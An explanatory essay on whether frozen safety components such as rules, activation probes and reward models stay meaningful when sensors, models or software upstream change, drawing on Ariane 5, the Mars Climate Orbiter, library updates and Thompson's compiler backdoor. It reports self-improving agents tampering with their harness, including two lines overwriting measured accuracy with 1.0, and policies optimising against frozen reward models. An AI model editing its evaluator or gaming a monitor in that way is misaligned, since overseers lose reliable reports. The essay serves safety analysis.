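# Whether a frozen safety component stays meaningful when everything feeding it can change

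## Frozen components and what feeds them

Engineers often protect a computer system by freezing one part of it. A frozen component is a filter, evaluator, rule or utility function whose code and parameters no longer change. The equipment and software that supply its input usually keep changing, as operators swap sensors, suppliers alter file formats and developers retrain models. How much the frozen component still guarantees after such changes is a practical question in industrial control, medical software and language model monitoring, and a theoretical one in the study of rational agents.

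Suppose a boiler's controller has one safety rule, which shuts the boiler down when the temperature reading exceeds 200. The sensor reports degrees Fahrenheit, so the rule acts once the water passes 93°C. If a technician later replaces the sensor with one that reports degrees Celsius, the unchanged rule won't act until the water passes 200°C, when the steam in a sealed boiler is at about fifteen times atmospheric pressure.

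| Water temperature | Fahrenheit sensor | Verdict | Celsius sensor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 176 | run | 80 | run |
| 100°C | 212 | shut down | 100 | run |
| 150°C | 302 | shut down | 150 | run |
| 210°C | 410 | shut down | 210 | shut down |

Let x be the state of the world, here the water temperature in Celsius. Let φ be everything that turns x into the number r that the rule receives, and let h be the rule itself, so that h(r) = 1 (shut down) if r > 200 and 0 otherwise. With the old sensor, φ(x) = 1.8x + 32, and h(φ(x)) equals 1 when x is above 93.3. With the new sensor, φ(x) = x, and h(φ(x)) equals 1 only when x is above 200. The composite h(φ(x)) controls the fuel valve, and it can change even when h is frozen. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the same composite for a fixed detector h applied to the internal numbers φ of a language model.

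The output of h is its verdict, which can be a flag, a score or a utility. The target is the condition in the world that the designers built h to detect or score, in this case dangerously hot water. Upstream is everything that produces h's input. The interface is the form in which upstream delivers its output, together with the assumptions each side relies on about that form. At the boiler, the form was a bare number, and the assumption that it stood for degrees Fahrenheit appeared nowhere in the code.

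### From the world to the action

There are usually several steps between the world and the component. In the boiler, hot water changes the electrical resistance of a metal element (the sensor), and the sensor sends a short digital message. A parser extracts a number from the message. The controller stores the number, perhaps after averaging it over ten seconds, and this stored value is its representation of the water. The rule compares the value with 200, and a relay cuts the fuel.

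A language-model service has the same chain with different parts. A person types a request. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns the tokens into long lists of numbers. A detector computes a score from the text or from those numbers, and the service answers or refuses. A fault or redesign at any of these steps can change the outcome for the same request.

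The boundary between the component and what feeds it is partly a choice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups a machine-learning model with the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output, and calls the group a constituent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft for aircraft systems from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, similarly treats the model and the data processing it needs as one entity for assurance. An inspector who approves such a group has approved some of φ along with h. The aircraft's surroundings remain outside the group, however broadly it is defined.

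### Five kinds of component

A rule module, such as the boiler rule, applies a condition that people wrote by hand. A larger example is an operating system's reference monitor, which checks every request to open a file or use a device against an access policy. The monitor reads records that stand for users, so a correct decision about a record is correct for the user only if the login system matched the user to the right record.

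A classifier with a threshold learns its condition from labelled examples. It returns a score, and the system raises a flag when the score is high enough. Many filters on language models work this way, using the text of the prompt or the answer as input. Duan notes that operators can reuse such a filter across models fairly easily, since every language model handles text. The filter has no access to what happens inside the model before the answer appears.

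A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Suppose a toy network produces three activations for a prompt: 0.2, −1.5 and 0.7. A linear probe multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 1, −2 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.35 = 3.55. Real networks produce thousands of activations per token at each layer. Duan's probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. A probe takes less compute than running a second model as a guard and adds little delay, but its weights fit the activations of one version of one model.

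A reward model is a learned scorer whose output developers use to train another model, the policy. People typically compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Usually, a gap of 0.8 between two scores corresponds to a 69% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that score well, so a frozen reward model receives text from a policy that keeps changing in response to its scores. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar setup, in which a fixed verifier returns 1 if an agent completed its task and 0 if it did not, while an optimiser rewrites the software through which the agent works.

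A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world. In decision theory, an agent combines it with a world model, which gives the probability of each state based on what the agent has observed and what it might do. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent controlling the boiler has a utility of 1 for "boiler intact" and 0 for "boiler burst". If its world model gives "intact" a probability of 0.99 after venting steam and 0.90 after further heating, those are also the expected utilities, so the agent vents. An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities it uses to model the world, and the utility function covers only that set. In the notation above, the world model belongs to φ and the utility function to h.

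### Thresholds, false positives and AUC

Classifiers and probes return scores, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at or above which a message is flagged. Suppose a filter gives five harmless messages the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four harmful messages the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9. At a threshold of 6, the filter flags one of the five harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 20%, and three of the four harmful messages, a true-positive rate, or recall, of 75%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

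Operators tend to choose the false-positive rate first, then set the threshold to match it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study a deployer who sets a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then freezes it. With 1,000 stored harmless prompts and no tied scores, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The rate has to be low because there is so much harmless traffic. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day will wrongly flag 10,000 of them at 1%, and 100,000 at 10%.

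AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. The nine messages form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The curve in the name plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all possible thresholds.

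That calculation doesn't use a particular threshold. If every score in the example rises by 2, the messages stay in the same order and the AUC is still 0.90. But the harmless messages now score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the unchanged threshold of 6 flags two of the five, doubling the false-positive rate to 40%. Shire and Kim point out that updating a language model can have this effect, because an update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged but can still move harmless prompts over the threshold. Anyone who checks a frozen filter only by its AUC will miss this kind of failure.

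### Why designers freeze them

The first attraction of freezing a component is that an audit of that component stays valid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before it goes on sale. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the agency called an algorithm "locked" if it returns the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples were static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. The machine-learning devices it had cleared by then typically used locked algorithms, and changing an algorithm beyond the original authorisation would probably require another review of the product. An algorithm that keeps learning after sale does not fit this procedure well, because the version in the clinic drifts from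 the one the reviewers examined.

A small safety component is also easier to audit. The security catalogue of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. Tamper resistance keeps an attacker from disabling the checks, constant invocation keeps an attacker from bypassing them, and small size gives analysts a fair chance of finding existing flaws. A designer who wants all three has good reason to put the safety check in a compact module and leave it unchanged while the rest of the system grows.

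Freezing a component also makes it more predictable. NIST defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. If a locked program misreads a scan in March, investigators can run it on the stored scan in September and reproduce the error. FDA notes that an adaptive program may give different outputs for the same input before and after an update. The first issue of the aviation draft by SAE International and EUROCAE excludes adaptive models. It allows only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, on the ground that preventing learning in service limits risk. The boiler rule was locked and deterministic throughout, but these assurances cover only what a component does with the input it receives.

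Tampering has become a pressing concern with AI agents that rewrite their own software. Such an agent runs inside a harness, the program that manages its memory, executes its commands and checks its work. If the agent can edit the harness, it may also be able to edit the part that grades it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a change that consists mostly of harmless edits but includes two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

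Wang and colleagues then had a language model audit the published records of five self-improving systems. The share of iterations with at least one finding of tampering ranged from 18.3% to 84.6% across the systems. On test cases with known answers, the model caught about 75% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits. The tampering category is also broad, covering faults in how a system runs, selects and records its variants, whether or not there was any intent to cheat. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the audit supports the modest claim that an evaluator is at risk when an optimiser can reach it.

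Shah and Kathrotia conclude that grading scripts and logs should be kept in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. The logs matter as much as the scripts because, in the two-line example, the edit would have replaced the evaluator's result before it was written to disk, even if the evaluator had been frozen and had computed the right accuracy.

### What changes upstream

Four kinds of upstream change come up again and again, and they do not all act on the same part of h(φ(x)).

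New formats or suppliers change how information reaches the component, as with the boiler's Celsius sensor. The FDA paper gives another example, in which a manufacturer extends its diagnostic software to CT scanners made by additional companies. The software still receives CT images, but some now come from different machines.

Updating a learned model changes its internal representations. Developers compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower body of text. Either operation changes φ for a probe that reads the model's activations. The probe's operator may not control these updates. Shire and Kim consider a deployer whose underlying model is replaced by a release the deployer did not schedule.

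The population of inputs x can change while φ stays the same. For example, a company that built its software for adults may start to offer it for children, a change the FDA paper lists under intended use. For a reward model, the new inputs come from the policy, which after some weeks of training writes answers unlike any that people compared when the reward model was built.

A new world model is the most drastic of the four, because it can remove the states to which the utility function assigned numbers. Suppose the boiler agent replaces its two-state model ("intact" and "burst") with a detailed physical model of the stress at each point in the steel. The utility function still contains a 1 and a 0, but the new model has no "intact" state to attach the 1 to, so a person or procedure has to decide which patterns of stress count as an intact boiler.

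## What staying meaningful would require

The boiler rule's code stayed exactly the same when its sensor changed. Its owners also wanted the rule to give the right verdicts on cases with known answers, to keep tracking the danger, meaning that its verdicts vary with whether the water is dangerously hot, and to keep serving the purpose for which they had installed it. A component can keep its code but fail the known cases, pass the known cases but stop tracking, or keep tracking but no longer serve its purpose.

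### Code, test results, tracking and purpose

Suppose that every spring a technician dips the boiler's sensor into four baths of water, at 80, 100, 150 and 210°C. After the switch to Celsius, the baths at 100 and 150°C no longer trigger a shutdown, so half the results have changed although the code is the same.

The test exposes the fault only because it starts with water. If the technician had stored the old readings (176, 212, 302 and 410) and typed them into the controller each spring, the rule would have passed every time, because a frozen rule always gives the same output for the same input. The inputs in a fixed test set therefore have to pass through the part that changed.

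A doorbell can pass a fixed test even when its ring no longer indicates a visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start to ring them, the sound no longer indicates a visitor, but the bell will still ring whenever an electrician presses the button to test it.

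Verdicts can also be correct by coincidence. A sensor stuck at 176 leads to the right verdict as long as the water happens to stay at 80°C. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires a lawful dependence between a signal and its source. His thermometer carries information about his own room, because it would not read 72°F unless the room were at 72°F, but it carries none about someone else's room that happens to be at the same temperature.

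A device's purpose can change while the device and its responses stay the same. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a coin tester built to accept US quarters in a soft-drink machine and later installed in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from quarter stock, and standard machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The tester accepts both coins in either country, but moving it to Panama changes which one it accepts by mistake, from the balboa to the US quarter.

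Dennett adds that an owner could also use the tester as a doorstop. It would still track quarters as well as before, accepting a quarter and rejecting a washer if someone fed them in, but nobody would be relying on it to do so.

### The argument

The case against relying on a frozen component alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A frozen component's verdict depends only on its input.
2. What that input indicates about the world depends on upstream.
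3. Upstream can change while the component stays the same.
4. So freezing the component does not fix what its verdict indicates about the world.

A frozen component's verdict depends only on its input, almost by definition. If the component also reads a clock, draws random numbers or stores earlier messages, those count as inputs too. If a new processor rounds numbers differently and this changes a verdict, the component wasn't fully frozen.

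Under Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that a source is in some condition if the probability of that condition is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A gas gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes that certain. A reading of 150 from the boiler's Fahrenheit sensor carries the information that the water is at about 66°C, which is safe. The same reading from the Celsius sensor carries the information that the water is at 150°C and the fuel should be off. The rule receives 150 and returns "run" in both cases.

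What an input reveals depends partly on what the receiver already knows. A technician who has heard about the new sensor can tell from a reading of 150 that the water is too hot. The frozen rule can't make that adjustment, because the number 200 reflects only what its designers knew about sensors when they chose it.

### The worst case

The conclusion is consistent with anything from slight drift to complete reversal. A short proof shows that complete reversal is possible if nothing limits what the upstream components can do.

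Suppose the frozen component h returns "safe" on some input a and "unsafe" on some input b. Let g be any function that labels each state of the world x "safe" or "unsafe". If the upstream φ sends a when g(x) is "safe" and b when g(x) is "unsafe", then h(φ(x)) = g(x) for every x. So an upstream that can send either a or b in each state of the world can make the frozen component's output match any yes/no function of the world.

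For the boiler, let a be 50 and b be 300. The four baths allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of verdicts, and each has an upstream that produces it. One upstream sends 300 for the cool bath and 50 for the three hot ones, so the unchanged rule shuts down a safe boiler and keeps a dangerous one running.

The proof needs only two inputs with different verdicts, so a more sophisticated component, such as a neural network with a billion parameters, is no better protected than the boiler rule. The proof also assumes that the upstream system has access to whatever g depends on. For example, an upstream system with only a thermometer cannot make the verdict follow the water level.

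Only a component that ignores its input is immune to every upstream change. If h returns the same verdict on all inputs, no φ can alter the result. If h returns different verdicts on a and b, the result will depend on whether φ always sends a or always sends b. An immune boiler rule would therefore either always cut the fuel or never cut it. Always cutting the fuel does prevent explosions, but the boiler produces no steam and the rule is useless as a detector.

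The same construction works for a component that returns scores, but only within the range it can return, which freezing does fix. A reward model whose last step maps every score to the interval from 0 to 1 will never return a 5, whatever text it receives.

### Erased and displaced information

Dretske's standard of certainty suits a fuel gauge better than a statistical filter. Suppose a filter flags 1% of a million harmless prompts and 75 of 100 harmful ones. A flagged prompt then has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, more than seventy times the 0.01% chance for a prompt picked at random. The flag still does not carry the information that the prompt is harmful under Dretske's definition, because that would require certainty.

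Dretske is strict because, under a looser standard, information could be lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the standard. Safety components usually sit at the end of such chains. Suppose the standard were 90%, and a signal C made B 91% likely while B made A 91% likely. Each link would pass, but C might make A only 83% likely, which is below the standard.

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), treats these cases as a matter of degree. It is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality applies to a chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y. Xie, in lecture notes for a Duke University course, states it as I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z), with equality only if Y adds no information about X once Z is known. If X is the target, Y the reading and Z the verdict, no rule can extract more information about the target than the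 reading contains.

A one-to-one recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, according to a theorem in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is one-to-one, so the new sensor's readings carry the same information as the old ones.

The difference can be quantified if the four baths are equally likely. Three of the four are above 93°C, so the initial uncertainty about the target is 0.81 bits. A third sensor can read no higher than 80°C, so it returns 80 for every bath.

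| Sensor | Bits about the target in the reading | In the frozen rule's verdict | In the best new rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Celsius | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Tops out at 80°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Celsius sensor displaces the information by reporting it in a form the frozen rule cannot use, and a new limit of 93 recovers all of it. The sensor that tops out erases the information, and no rule can restore it from a reading that is always 80, so the owners would have to buy a better sensor. Displacement can also happen inside a language model. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an updated model may still encode a safety distinction that the old probe no longer reads reliably.

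Mutual information has its own limitation, which is that it doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from reversed ones. A component that returns "safe" for every dangerous bath and "unsafe" for the harmless one still carries 0.81 bits, because anyone who knows about the swap can reverse the labels. But a relay wired to cut the fuel on "unsafe" can't reverse them. High mutual information therefore shows that the component can be repaired, but an engineer still has to check that its current verdicts are right.

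Displaced information is also not always practical to recover. Encryption is the standard example, since most readers of an encrypted text can't use the information in it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with a label unchanged, because Shannon's measure allows for unlimited computation, including any needed to decrypt the text.

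*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures how much information a chosen family of functions can extract, instead of assuming a reader with unlimited computing power. Under this measure, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting an intercepted message, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. A frozen component is an extreme case in which the family contains only one function.

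The choice of family matters for probes. Take a toy network with two activations, each either 1 or −1, and suppose that after an update a prompt is harmful exactly when the two have different signs. The activations fully determine whether a prompt is harmful, but a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe that multiplies the activations can classify all four. Retraining a linear probe would therefore recover only part of the accuracy lost in the update, and an engineer who tried only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the distinction.

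Learned representations can also make more of the information about a label usable by a given family of probes, although they cannot contain more Shannon information about the label than the raw input does. An upgrade may therefore make harmful prompts easier for a new probe to detect while causing the old one to fail.

### Meaning and malfunction

So far, "indicates" has meant "carries information about", and in that sense it is hard to see how a stale detector could be wrong. With the Fahrenheit sensor, "run" carries the information that the water is no hotter than 93°C. With the Celsius sensor, it carries the information that the water is no hotter than 200°C, which is true every time the rule returns "run". If the verdict meant only what it currently indicates, the rule would now be a different detector that works perfectly. Dretske accepts that information is never false, and compares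 false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck, so he needs something else to explain error.

Dretske begins his answer with maps, where a patch of blue ink means water because map-makers gave it the job of carrying that information. It still means water when a careless map-maker prints it over dry land. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later held that a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating. On this view, the boiler rule's "run" still means that the water is safe. At 150°C that is false, and the rule is malfunctioning as part of the system, although its code is doing what it always did.

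The philosopher Ruth Millikan reaches a similar result in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). She derives an item's function from how it or its predecessors came to exist, regardless of what it can do now. A can opener's function is still to open cans, even if it is too defective to open one. The account covers artifacts as well as organs such as hearts and kidneys.

Millikan explains a signal's content through the systems that respond to it, which she calls its consumers. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving protects them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. A splash without danger is an error, and the beavers waste some energy by diving. On her account, the signal need not be reliable, as long as it corresponded to danger often enough for the consumers to benefit. The account therefore fits filters whose flags are mostly false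 alarms. At the boiler, the consumer is the relay that cuts the fuel, and cutting the fuel is useful only if "shut down" corresponds to dangerously hot water.

On Dretske's account, it is hard to say which link in a causal chain something has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Millikan's approach favours low oxygen, because that is what the bacteria need. But the encyclopedia's older version notes that a frog catching flies also needs the nearer links in the chain, since its tongue catches them only when light reflects off them and forms an image on its retina.

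The boiler's owners could have this argument with their supplier. The supplier might say that the rule's function was to detect readings above 200, and that it has therefore never failed. The owners would reply that they bought the rule to protect them from hot water, not high readings. People can settle this kind of dispute when it concerns an artifact. Dennett holds that only the shared intentions of designers, builders, owners and users make his coin tester a detector of quarters rather than of both quarters and slugs. A specification that names hot water as the target records those intentions.

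The record is less informative for a learned classifier, because a set of labelled examples may fit more than one target. Dretske discusses a child who learns the concept of water from samples that all contain oxygen atoms. To find out whether the child has learned "water" or "contains oxygen", one has to test the child on rust or air. The labels may also be consistently wrong from the start. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's do not easily allow for representations that misrepresent in the same way every time. If annotators had marked every message containing a swear word as harmful, a filter's history alone might suggest that its function was to detect swear words. A written statement of the filter's purpose would be evidence against that.

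These theories change the wording of the conclusion more than its force. On these accounts, a stale verdict can keep its meaning after losing the information that made it trustworthy. The owners then have a standard for calling the verdict wrong, but they are no better protected from the steam.

In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, Millikan (1991) distinguishes false representations from things that are not representations. "Run" at 150°C is false, but a utility attached to a state missing from the agent's new world model may no longer be about anything.

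### How far upstream really moves

The most promising objection to the argument is that its third premise, that upstream can change, is too weak. The proof of the worst case counts every upstream anyone could describe, including ones nobody will ever install. Dretske faced the same difficulty in defining information. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, its leads could change resistance, or a prankster could interfere. "If every logical possibility is deemed a possibility, then everything is noise," he writes, and no instrument would ever carry information. He therefore treats certain background facts as fixed, calls them channel conditions, and assigns their failure a probability of zero.

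This is a fair account of how people use instruments, and it supports a qualified trust in frozen components. Dretske also admits that the choice of what to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary, or pragmatic. At the boiler, the sensor's units were a channel condition until the technician opened the cabinet. The signal could even be reversed, because thermistors, a common kind of temperature sensor, come in two types, one whose electrical resistance rises with temperature and one whose resistance falls. A controller that works from raw resistance would respond backwards if someone fitted the wrong type.

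Limiting upstream changes makes it possible to guarantee how a frozen component will behave. If the Fahrenheit sensor is never off by more than 2°C, the frozen rule will cut the fuel somewhere between 91.3 and 95.3°C. A limit of 10°C widens the range to 83.3 to 103.3°C, and without a limit we can't give a range. A component can therefore keep more or less of its meaning, depending on the kind of change. For example, Duan found that frozen probes rarely went stale when developers compressed the underlying language model, but often did after fine-tuning.

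The limit is the weak point because it rests on an assumption about the sensor. The rule cannot check that assumption from a single reading, since a reading of 150 looks the same whichever sensor sent it. Somebody has to establish the limit by testing the upstream components, and test them again when they change.

The limit is also harder to defend when something upstream adapts to the verdicts. A supplier who switches to Celsius has no stake in which boilers the rule then misses. But training a policy against a frozen reward model searches for an upstream component that sends the input that gets the wanted verdict, which the proof only assumed.

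## Changed formats, suppliers and software

People who change something upstream may not know that a frozen component depends on it, and such changes have destroyed a rocket and broken thousands of programs. These failures are well documented because investigators can often rerun the unchanged code on the new input.

### Ranges and units

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The launcher measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit's design, particularly its software, was almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

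One routine in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It also ran for about 40 seconds of flight, when its results were useless, so that Ariane 4's operators could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The routine computed a value called the horizontal bias, which rises with horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value passed the limit and the conversion failed. The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.

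A backup unit with identical hardware and software was running in parallel, but it had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. A duplicate protects against random faults, such as a chip burning out, but both units relied on the same assumption about velocity. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern. The launcher's central computer read the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

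The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow and had protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. They didn't record this reasoning in the source code, and the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. As a result, nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, and the full-flight simulations used a software model in place of the real unit. After the accident, engineers ran the old software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

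The Board presumed that the alignment routine was kept because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise. This is a common reason for freezing a component, but the software's good record came from Ariane 4 flights, where it had never received the input it would get on Ariane 5.

Unlike the overflow, a wrong unit may raise no error, as happened with the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998. During the nine-month cruise, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds,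 would therefore appear in the file as 10, and the navigation software would treat it as 10 newton-seconds.

Each error was small, but the spacecraft's lopsided solar array made the thrusters fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Most of the thrust was also at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so Doppler measurements could not detect it directly. The navigators aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. Later calculations put the closest approach at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below about 80 km.

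The file broke the specification from the start rather than going stale, but the case is still useful evidence of which interface faults people fix. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, until the team corrected them. Within about a week of using the corrected files, the navigators noticed something wrong with the modelled firings, but they pursued the problem by email and never resolved it. The spacecraft's own software used the right units and regularly sent its velocity changes to Earth. The investigators thought an early comparison with those figures might have exposed the mistake.

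### Updates that keep the format

Most programs now depend on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain and update. Maintainers usually signal the risk of an update through semantic versioning, which gives each release three numbers. They promise that an update from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 only fixes bugs, and that an update to 2.4.0 adds features without breaking existing programs. They use 3.0.0 to warn that the update may break existing programs.

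Maintainers keep this promise most of the time. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) analysed 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries in Maven Central, a large public repository, and found that 83.4% complied with the convention. But 20.1% of the releases that should have been compatible contained a breaking change. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the 293,817 client programs, mainly because the others didn't use the parts that changed.

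These figures give some support to the view that upstream changes are rarely large enough to matter. However, they cover only binary incompatibility, where an already compiled program no longer links correctly with the new library. If a function keeps its name and inputs but returns something different, the program still links, and the figures leave the change out.

Such behavioural changes are common. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, cites a count of 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the main repository for JavaScript, of which 68% were behavioural. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls used the lodash library to pick three random items from a list. Version 3.10.1 returned a list of three, but version 4.17.21 ignored the number and returned a single item. The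 plugin then stored an empty list of cafés and failed six tests. The error messages pointed to the test file and did not mention lodash.

The jump from 3 to 4 at least warned of possible trouble. A language with strict type checking would probably have caught this error too, because a list and a single item have different types. But Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can have the same type, and so can the scores of two versions of a classifier. The review by Chen and colleagues describes how the maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, changed one default setting between versions 0.21 and 0.22. With the same client code and training data, accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82 without any error message. But the owner of a later component with a threshold tuned to the old model's scores would have had no warning that the scores had changed.

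A break may also come from a library the owner never chose. In npm, 57.8% of the breaks that showed up in client programs came from indirect dependencies, the libraries that a program's own libraries use.

Documentation is of limited help. An earlier study cited in *Who Broke Me?* found that only 27.7% of behavioural incompatibilities were documented. Reading the code is also impractical, because the old and new library versions in the paper's 100 test cases typically differed by more than 100,000 lines. Chen and colleagues instead run a failing test with both versions, record what each library call returns, and look for the first relevant difference. Giving this evidence to a language-model agent raised its rate of successful repairs by up to 17%.

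The method needs a test that fails, but *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that client programs' tests are often too weak to detect behavioural changes. Many developers postpone upgrades. This freezes the upstream software as well, but it delays security fixes.

### Compilers

In all these cases, the component's code stayed the same and something around it changed. A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and auditors read, into a binary, the instructions that the processor carries out. It can therefore change the component itself while the source code stays the same.

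*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless example. The compiler for the programming language C is itself a C program. Suppose a programmer wants it to treat the symbol "\v" as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The source no longer contains the number, and each new compiler gets it from the one before.

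Thompson used this inheritance for an attack. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. He also made it insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete the changes from the source. Both programs then had clean source code, but a newly compiled login program would still accept his password.

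Freezing a component's source does not freeze the component, because recompiling the source can produce different instructions. Freezing the binary stops later compilers from altering it, but preserves whatever an earlier compiler put in. There are also layers below the binary. Thompson points out that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode as they could a compiler.

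Compilers also alter behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 25 August 2025 the company deployed code to improve how its Claude models select each token. The code triggered a dormant bug in the compiler for the TPU chips on which some of the models ran. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic attributed the problems users noticed entirely to infrastructure, so a filter reading that model's answers could have received different text without anyone retraining the model.

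### New codes for old measurements

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system had its own code for each measurement, so heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. Nurses were still measuring the same thing, but a program that looked for item 211 would find no heart rates in the new records.

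Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on models that use a patient's first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care. They used 21,877 stays and tested each model only on years after those in its training data. They first gave the models the 181 raw codes, then used expert knowledge to group the codes into 68 clinical concepts. For example, codes 211 and 220045 both became heart rate, and three ways of measuring blood glucose became one concept. The table gives the largest fall in AUC between a model's first test year and any later one.

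| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that allows for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, lost the most performance with the raw codes, and grouping the codes prevented about four-fifths of that loss. The heart rates were still in the records, under a different code. The smaller losses that remained might come from changes in patients or treatment, which regrouping the codes would not undo.

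The researchers retrained these models every year on all the earlier records, so the models weren't frozen. Even so, most of them didn't recover quickly after 2008. GRU-D began to recover once it had about two years of new data. A frozen model trained only on CareVue records could not have learned the new codes.

Automatic methods worked less well than the experts' grouping. Using a standard statistical method to compress the raw codes into fewer variables gave worse results than using the raw codes directly. Software that matched the codes' written descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but it didn't help the other two models recover. But the experts' grouping was specific to this database, so another hospital would have to make its own.

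The usual way of testing such models had hidden much of the problem. Researchers typically shuffled records from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, since the public version of the data concealed the dates. The random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the raw codes when tested that way, but averaged 0.76 in the chronological test.

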